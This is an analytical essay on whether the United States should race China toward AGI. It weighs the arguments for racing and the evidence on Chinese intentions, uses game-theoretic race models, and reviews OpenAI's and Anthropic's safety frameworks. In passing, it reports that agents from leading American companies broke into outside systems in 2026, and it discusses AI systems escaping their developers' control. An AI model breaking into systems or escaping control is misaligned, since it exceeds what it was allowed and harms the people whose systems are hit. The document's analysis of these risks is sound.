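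If AI eventually does everything people can do at lower cost, wages will come under pressure and labour's share of income will fall, whether that takes five years or 50. Gradual disempowerment could also happen at any pace of AI development. A slower pace would help only if countries used the extra time to spread ownership and strengthen their institutions.

The risk of a coup depends more on the gap between the leader and everyone else than on the overall pace. A sudden jump in capability could give one group an overwhelming advantage before courts, rival companies or the armed forces understood what it had. Slower progress would make such a surprise less likely. But if a government slowed progress by allowing only one company to work at the frontier, it could create the same kind of gap by law.

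## The argument for racing and the evidence about China

War, loss of control and upheaval at home are all reasons not to hurry. Many advocates of racing accept that these dangers are real but argue that holding back would be worse, because a rival would then build advanced AI first.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they reconstruct the case for it from four premises:

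1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Every country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing to AGI, or is likely to start.

The argument depends on all four premises. If AGI were 50 years away, a government would not need to race yet. If AGI didn't bring dominance, the runner-up could catch up. If it made no difference who dominated, coming second would be no great loss. And if no rival were racing, a country could take its time and still come first.

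The first premise has become easier to accept. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that predicted dates have since moved earlier quickly, and that many experts now expect AGI within a decade. The second premise is much more doubtful, because nuclear deterrents might survive and followers might stay close to the leader.

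If each of the four premises independently has a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 24 percent. An advocate of racing can reply that a 24 percent chance of foreign domination is still far too high. That is fair, but a government that accepts this reply should take the risks created by racing just as seriously, even if their probability is also well below 50 percent.

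Advocates have three supporting arguments. One is that AGI could bring enormous benefits, so each year of delay would do harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a good reason to want fast progress, but not a reason to want a particular country to finish first. A Chinese cancer drug would help an American patient as much as an American drug would, if China were willing to sell it.

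Another argument is that safety research depends on frontier models. Findings about weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, and strong systems could do some of the research themselves. If slowing AI development slowed alignment research equally, a delay would achieve little. However, frontier models help safety research only if companies use them for it. OpenAI formed a team to build an automated alignment researcher, but it disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, had not given it the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. The need for frontier models is also a stronger argument for giving researchers powerful models than for building the next one quickly. If a developer waited an extra six months before training a successor, its researchers would have six more months to study the current model.

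The third supporting argument is that recursive self-improvement could shorten the contest. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, AGI and a decisive advantage may soon follow, so a country that waits for clearer evidence may wait too long. Such a speedup would make the first two premises more plausible, but it would also raise the risk of losing control of AI.

### How officials and executives put it

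The argument is usually much shorter in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan that July by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI.

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, was blunter in a January 2026 memo. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment", so he put speed first while accepting that the systems might not do what their users intended. The memo was about the armed forces' use of AI, not about AGI.

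In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Those two aims are almost exactly the two rules that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw from race framing.

President Trump responded to the call for pacing on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei's first essay. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. He blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that "won't happen", and said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help address the risks. Winning could reduce the risk that China would use AI against the United States, but it wouldn't stop an American system from escaping its developer's control. *Why Trump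 will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

Some of the officials who talk about a race don't accept the first premise. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the prospect of AGI arriving soon as "a distraction" that events had "effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. For officials who think this way, winning means getting the world to use American technology. If AGI isn't close, the case for accepting extra danger to save a few months is much weaker.

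American policy on chips reflects this disagreement. The administration that published the Action Plan also resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes. It later allowed sales of the H200 under certain conditions. David Sacks defended such sales by arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because otherwise China would have more reason to build its own. The sales make sense in a contest for market share but would be hard to justify in a race to superintelligence.

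Amodei takes the possibility of AGI more seriously than Krishnan does, and he wants to slow down. But he thinks democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the lead were seven months, American companies could spend about seven extra months on safety before China caught up, or longer if China also slowed down. He fears that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid, and that if those projects succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily.

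In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This seems unfair, because Amodei treats loss of control and Chinese domination as separate possibilities. Bauschard is more persuasive when he asks what kind of lead would matter. A Chinese cyberweapon that Americans could neither detect nor stop would be a serious threat, but a slightly higher score for a Chinese model might make no military difference. Amodei's worry about alignment is also harder to accept after agents from the leading American companies broke into outside systems in 2026.

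### National interest and the good of the world

The four premises imply that the United States should race because coming second would be bad for the United States. Some advocates make the stronger claim that an American victory would be better for everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

A Chinese official could make the same self-interested argument. If AGI brings dominance, China has as much reason to fear American dominance as the United States has to fear China's. The argument therefore implies that both countries should race, even if both would be safer if neither did.

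The moral claim needs more support. A LessWrong post by Mateusz, written with the research group Convergence Analysis, treats it as a separate thesis, that it would be good for the United States to gain a decisive advantage, other things being equal. The main reason is that an authoritarian government with such an advantage might abolish free elections everywhere and make its rule permanent, which a democracy seems less likely to do. An advocate needs to show only that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, not that it would be good.

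But the case for racing depends on the winner remaining a democracy, and AI systems that let a country dominate others could help a few people seize power at home. A race could also leave the United States more powerful than China but worse off than if neither had raced, and people in countries such as Brazil or India might reasonably prefer that nobody win.

The moral case can give China more reason to race. In 2024 Amodei described an "entente strategy", in which democracies would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported democracy, and authoritarian countries that refused would face a superior military. Amodei saw this as a way to spread freedom, but the Chinese leadership would see it as a plan to end Communist Party rule.

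### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from that year. But a country can aim to lead in AI as it might in cars or solar panels, without trying to reach superintelligence first.

China's recent plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, aims to spread AI through industry, chiefly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. Transformer notes that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does commit to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it doesn't choose an approach. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam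 engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that many countries eventually shared. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests something widely useful more than superhuman.

The Chinese government's actions in the first half of the decade also didn't look like a crash programme. Transformer reports no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project would need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in 2025, governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. Developers also still released many of their best models for anyone to download, which a country would be unlikely to allow if it believed its survival depended on being first.

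There is evidence on the other side. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), and a Reuters report that China had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Even if the bank spent all the money in one year, that would be only about half of the $285.9 billion in private investment in American AI that the Stanford report found. The travel warning is more interesting because it suggests that Beijing had begun to treat its researchers as people with secrets to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

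The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have had much less money for it than their American rivals. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising, including its stock market listing, at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Someone who believes this would put more money into robots and less into ever larger language models.

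But looking only at China's government may be a mistake. The US government hasn't pooled all American compute either, yet American companies are moving as fast as they can. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the rhetoric of the AI race, argues that the real race to AGI is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". A Chinese company could join that race without a national plan, and Moonshot's recent models make this easier to imagine than it was when he wrote.

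#### Unwilling or unable

If China isn't racing, the reason may be that its leaders don't want to or that its companies don't have enough chips. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming bans on advanced chips. He, at least, would apparently go faster if he could get more of those chips.

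In May 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) described Huawei's Ascend 910C as comparable to the best American chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire argues that the important figure is total computing power, which depends on both the number and quality of the chips a country can make. The two views are compatible. If a Chinese chip were 80 percent as powerful as an American one but China could make only a tenth as many, China would add only 8 percent as much computing power as the United States.

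Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on compute and AGI. Spreading AI through the economy suits China better, since it has strong industries and plenty of data from them. If she is right, China's strategy could change when its supply of chips does. That is an argument for export controls even if China isn't racing today. But controls also encourage China to build chips that the United States can't withhold. In August 2025, after Beijing had summoned Nvidia over suspicions about its products, UTS (2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency.

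Public documents can't rule out a secret Chinese project to build superintelligence. The Manhattan Project, for example, didn't appear in American economic plans. But a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, and people who claim it exists should be able to point to evidence. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the 2024 report recommending an American Manhattan Project for AGI cited no evidence for its claims about China's intentions.

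The evidence fairly strongly suggests that the Chinese state was not racing to superintelligence in early 2026. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reached the same conclusion. China's next steps are much harder to predict. The models of 2026 can do far more, including in cyberwarfare, than those available when Chinese officials wrote the AI+ Initiative, and American leaders have been saying all year that the winner will take everything.

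### How race talk can start a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an American decision to race could make the fourth premise true by creating a security dilemma. American leaders say they are racing China for dominance and expand their AI programmes. Chinese leaders conclude that they could end up at America's mercy, so they speed up too, and the Americans see this as proof that they were right.

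People often defend racing by saying that China will race whatever the United States does. Suppose instead that the chance of China racing is 30 percent if the United States holds back and 80 percent if the United States races. An American decision to race would then raise the chance by 50 percentage points. If China did race, American officials would probably feel vindicated, although they would never find out whether China would have raced if they had waited.

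If the chances were 80 and 85 percent instead, holding back would do little to restrain China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country can also use deterrence and agreements to dissuade its rival.

There are signs that this process has begun. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Race talk can also weaken people who favour caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing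 for safety rules. In Washington in 2026, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing international AI regulation on a panel with two Chinese scientists.

Talk of a race probably matters less than the policies behind it. Chinese leaders can see American export controls, data centres and hacking agents, and would worry about them even if American politicians never used the word "race". Americans also did not start the rivalry alone, since their fears grew partly out of China's 2017 AI plan. A change of tone would therefore do little by itself, but it might make it easier for officials on both sides to propose restraint without looking weak or naive.

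The Cold War shows the risk of acting on exaggerated fears. In the late 1950s American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was ahead. The missiles the United States built in response to these claims gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more of its own.

### Who gains from the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story and some may be exaggerating, but many have something to gain from it.

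The clearest gain for technology companies from the race argument is lighter regulation. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, set up a website with funding from Andreessen's firm, where they warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for weaker copyright restrictions on training data. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He thinks this belief is wrong, partly because technical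 leads disappear within months, while the harm from weaker safeguards can last much longer.

Race talk can also bring in public money. Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more, and they won large contracts. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them government support. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive.

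None of this shows that the threat is false, but officials should ask for evidence from people who have nothing to sell. AI companies also disagree about policy. Anthropic cites the danger from China when it argues for tighter export controls, while Nvidia opposes those controls and says that America wins by sharing its technology. If companies can cite the same race to justify both selling chips to China and refusing to sell them, appealing to it does little to settle the policy.

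### What the public wants

Most Americans seem to prefer safety rules to faster AI development. Gallup surveyed American adults in 2025 in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to promote American competitiveness in technology. About 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Only 9 percent wanted development to be as fast as possible at the expense of such rules. But people who prefer safety to speed in general might answer differently if they expected China to pull ahead.

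Voters' objections to AI are often more local. Superville and Tang report that Americans in both parties are increasingly alarmed about the farmland and water that data centres use, and about rising electricity bills. Trump has continued to support data centres, though politicians in both parties are distancing themselves from them. People who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence, but if enough communities refused data centres, American companies would still find it harder to race.

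## How rivalry changes the choice between speed and safety

A government deciding how fast to develop AI has to guess what its rivals will do. If they will hurry anyway, its caution may only help them win. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, helps work out when that worry is justified and what would make restraint worthwhile.

### Two countries, one choice

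Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, describe two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between cautious and accelerated development. Accelerating means moving faster by putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country will build AGI first, and the results depend on four quantities:

- A is the benefit of building AGI first.
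- B is the benefit of coming second and adopting the technology later.
- c is a cost that both countries pay if either one accelerates. It covers dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still finishes first against an accelerating one. It is less than one half.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows what a country can expect using the illustrative values A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3.

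| The country's choice and its rival's | Formula | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates, rival is cautious | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| It is cautious, rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the rival is cautious. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent. Finishing first is worth 6 more than finishing second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Accelerating also brings a loss of c, so it is worthwhile only if c is less than 1.2. In general, accelerating against a cautious rival is worthwhile when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where A and B are the values of finishing first and second, and x is the cautious side's chance of finishing first when the other accelerates (30 percent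 in this example).

If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 6, when both could have got 7 by holding back. A promise to hold back would not help much by itself, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

If c is 2, a country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers to be cautious too, because 7 is better than 6.2. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives mutual assured destruction as an example, since neither side wants to attack as long as it trusts the other not to. In a game like this, an agreement depends more on reassuring each side that the other will be cautious than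 on punishing a side that isn't.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the case for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma. They reject this framing because they expect racing to be bad even for the country that races. In the RAND model, this would mean that c is large compared with the extra chance of winning.

### Why recognising the danger isn't enough

Now suppose the rival accelerates. Both countries will lose c whatever the first country does, so c no longer affects its decision. It can expect 5.8 − c if it is cautious and 7 − c if it accelerates. Accelerating is better by 1.2 even if c is 100 and the choice is between −94.2 and −93.

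Mutual acceleration is therefore always an equilibrium in this model, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. Two governments could agree that a race would probably end in catastrophe and still race, because each expected the other to race.

When the danger is larger, a country needs less trust in its rival for restraint to be worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the rival will be cautious. Accelerating gains a country 1.2 in either case, but it adds the harm c only if the rival would otherwise have held back. Caution is the better choice when q × c is more than 1.2. If c is 2, a country has to be more than 60 percent confident that its rival will be cautious. If c is 12, just over 10 percent is enough, which is close to the threshold in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

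Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers. Restraint is more fragile if they don't. Suppose American officials think c is 2 and Chinese officials think it is 1. China will accelerate whatever the United States does, and if the Americans know this, they will accelerate too. One optimistic government can start a race that the other would have avoided. American officials don't even agree with each other about whether AGI is near, so it is a strong assumption that Washington and Beijing share the same beliefs.

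### Choosing again and again

Governments can change course as research goes on, so Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive and the game continues. Until AGI arrives, both countries earn returns, such as income from better AI products.

If countries choose between speed and caution repeatedly, each can punish a rival that cheats. In one version, both are cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The country that cheats has a better chance of finishing first for one round. If AGI doesn't arrive in that round, the countries enter an even race that lowers each country's payoff by c.

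Ignoring interim returns, restraint holds if the shared cost c is greater than (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). The formula includes (1 − p), the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, because cheating gives an advantage only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts. If that chance is 10 percent, the advantage in the example falls from 1.2 to 0.12. A shared cost of 1 is then more than enough to prevent a race, although it was too small when the countries chose only once.

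A "round" is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, a country that needs a month to do so gives its rival a 5 percent chance of winning by surprise. If it needs a year, the chance is about 46 percent. With a shared cost of 0.3, restraint would hold with a one-month delay but not with a one-year delay.

What countries earn before AGI arrives could also undermine restraint. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, an average of nine rounds pass without it. If two racing countries each earn 0.2 more per round than two cautious ones, each earns an extra 1.8 over those nine rounds, which is more than a shared cost of 1. Abraham and colleagues find that long-term restraint is possible with a high p if both countries earn more in the meantime by being cautious than by accelerating. That could be true if haste causes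 accidents and a public backlash, but faster development also brings in money from better models sooner.

The model assumes that the chance of AGI is the same in every round, but recursive self-improvement would probably make it rise. As AGI came closer, a country that cheated would have a better chance of winning before the other could respond. If both countries knew which round was the last, neither would fear punishment for accelerating in that round, so both would accelerate. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

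In the model, acceleration also affects only who builds AGI, not when it arrives. The model therefore leaves out the main advantage of slowing down together, more time to make the technology safe, and the main drawback, a longer wait for its benefits.

In another RAND model, repeated play makes the rivalry worse. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would have the highest growth if they cooperated but end up sabotaging each other. Preventive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs also worsen the rivalry. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

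Repeated interaction can lead rivals to lasting restraint or lasting retaliation, so the two models don't contradict each other. But sabotage has to work well enough to justify the risk, and Mazarr doubts that either country could credibly threaten the other's AI programme without nuclear weapons.

### More rivals, and rivals who know more

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among any number of teams. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, skill affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

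The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the risk of disaster calculated from the model's formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
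| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. When five equally careful teams know nothing about anyone's skill, each wins a fifth of the time, compared with half the time in a race of two. A team that cuts corners therefore bears less of the extra risk in the larger race.

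Information increases the danger because it lets the leader see how little safety it can maintain without losing the race. At maximum enmity, a team with a lead of 0.2 in skill chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Frontier AI developers are probably closest to the last column of the table, because public rankings show them roughly how far ahead or behind they are.

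Adding teams sometimes reduces the risk. If teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many competitors. With μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. Mergers would reduce the number of racers but would also concentrate power, an effect the model leaves out. Their result about information seems to conflict with RAND's, since a country in a coordination game needs to know that its rival is being careful. But seeing that a rival has kept its safeguards has a different effect from seeing that it is only a week behind. Inspections would ideally reveal how carefully a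 rival works but not how close it is to finishing, though in practice it may be hard to learn one without learning something about the other.

### Whether one country's caution makes anyone safer

The RAND model assumes that both countries incur all of c as soon as either accelerates, even if the cautious one finishes first. A country therefore can't reduce the danger by holding back once its rival accelerates. The model's most pessimistic result, that mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium, depends on this debatable assumption.

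Abraham and colleagues accept that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If the second country's acceleration added more than 1.2 to the shared cost, that country would do better to stay cautious, even if its rival was racing.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to model superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it "paused" to maximise safety. When the winner takes everything, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C.

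With the model's uncertainty about the technology set low, two equally capable countries that both race each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses while the other races, the pausing country's chance of winning falls to about 18 percent and the risk of catastrophe falls to about 12.3 percent. Pausing therefore lowers that country's chance of a safe victory by about 24 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 2.7 points, which is worthwhile if C is more than about 9.

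The formulas in the paper's appendix give three ranges of C for these two countries. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game. If it is above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is then less likely to decide who wins.

Two people could accept the mathematics and still disagree about whether to race, because they choose different values for C. Someone who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction would probably put C well above 9. An official who thinks losing to a foreign rival would be nearly as bad as extinction would choose a much lower number.

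The RAND model also treats the two countries as identical, and unequal countries may behave differently. Suppose one country would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader would rather pause, even though its rival is racing and its own chance of winning falls to 62 percent. The follower would rather race, because the leader's pause improves its chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It gives some support to Amodei's plan to use part of a lead to work on safety, but it also suggests that a follower may respond by hurrying.

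These results shouldn't carry too much weight. The 15 percent figure is a rough judgement based on surveys of experts. The model also assumes that a country can pause and still finish first with a perfectly safe system, so its "pause" looks more like very careful development than a moratorium. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence.

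*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much gloomier conclusion by assuming that governments care about relative power. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because alignment work slows capability growth, each country cuts that work to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from leaving the danger of misalignment out of the measure of security. The model may describe how some officials think, but it doesn't show that they are right.

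### When second place isn't so bad

The incentive to race also depends on the gap between first and second place. In the RAND example, raising B from 4 to 8 reduces the benefit of accelerating from 1.2 to 0.4. When c is 1, this change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The real gap may be fairly small if followers can copy a leader within months and keep their nuclear deterrents.

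Second place could even be better than first, because a follower can copy what works and avoid the leader's mistakes. Both countries would then prefer to be cautious whatever the other did. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but don't include it in their main model. A belief that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage has the opposite effect, because it makes second place look almost worthless. This is one way that talking about a race can lead countries to start racing.

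### How people behave in an experimental race

People may not weigh these payoffs carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could make a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe move raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

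Contrary to the two main predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor players' general attitude to risk significantly affected how often they chose the unsafe move. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move just after their rival had made one.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind seemed more willing to take risks, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when carelessness endangers everyone. It does suggest that warnings about danger may have less influence than seeing a rival behave carefully.

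### What companies promise to do if rivals are careless

According to Axios, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 said that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. The same problem appears in the voluntary frameworks that AI companies use to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, apparently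 meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

The April 2025 framework was still in use in the autumn of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 update when it named Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

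OpenAI's clause makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already download a model that helps criminals write malicious software, strict safeguards on a similar model may only lead criminals to use the downloadable one. The clause is much harder to justify for loss of control, because a rival's dangerous system doesn't make OpenAI's any less likely to escape, and two badly controlled systems are probably more dangerous than one.

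Anthropic has changed its policy more. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier framework committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive as saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

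Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the steps it will take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

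Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
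- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

These promises leave out the situation that people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that is a statement of intent. It also admits that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. If there were five competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all five only about a third of the time.

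Anthropic's policy is close to the cautious strategy in a coordination game, because the company holds back if the others do. But if every company waits for proof that the others are being careful, they can all keep racing even though they would all prefer to slow down.

Companies sometimes slow down unilaterally. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

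A pure prisoner's dilemma would not predict this. A likely reason is that the careless company itself bears part of the harm from an accident, through lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators. This incentive helps prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but it gives much less protection against a catastrophe so large that the company's own losses would be a tiny part of the total.

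### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes others to copy it. He says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

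In the RAND model, a careful company would give up less of its chance of winning if it attracted enough good researchers to make up most of the speed it lost. Its chance of beating a careless rival might rise from 30 to 45 percent, and the benefit of accelerating would then fall from 1.2 to 0.3.

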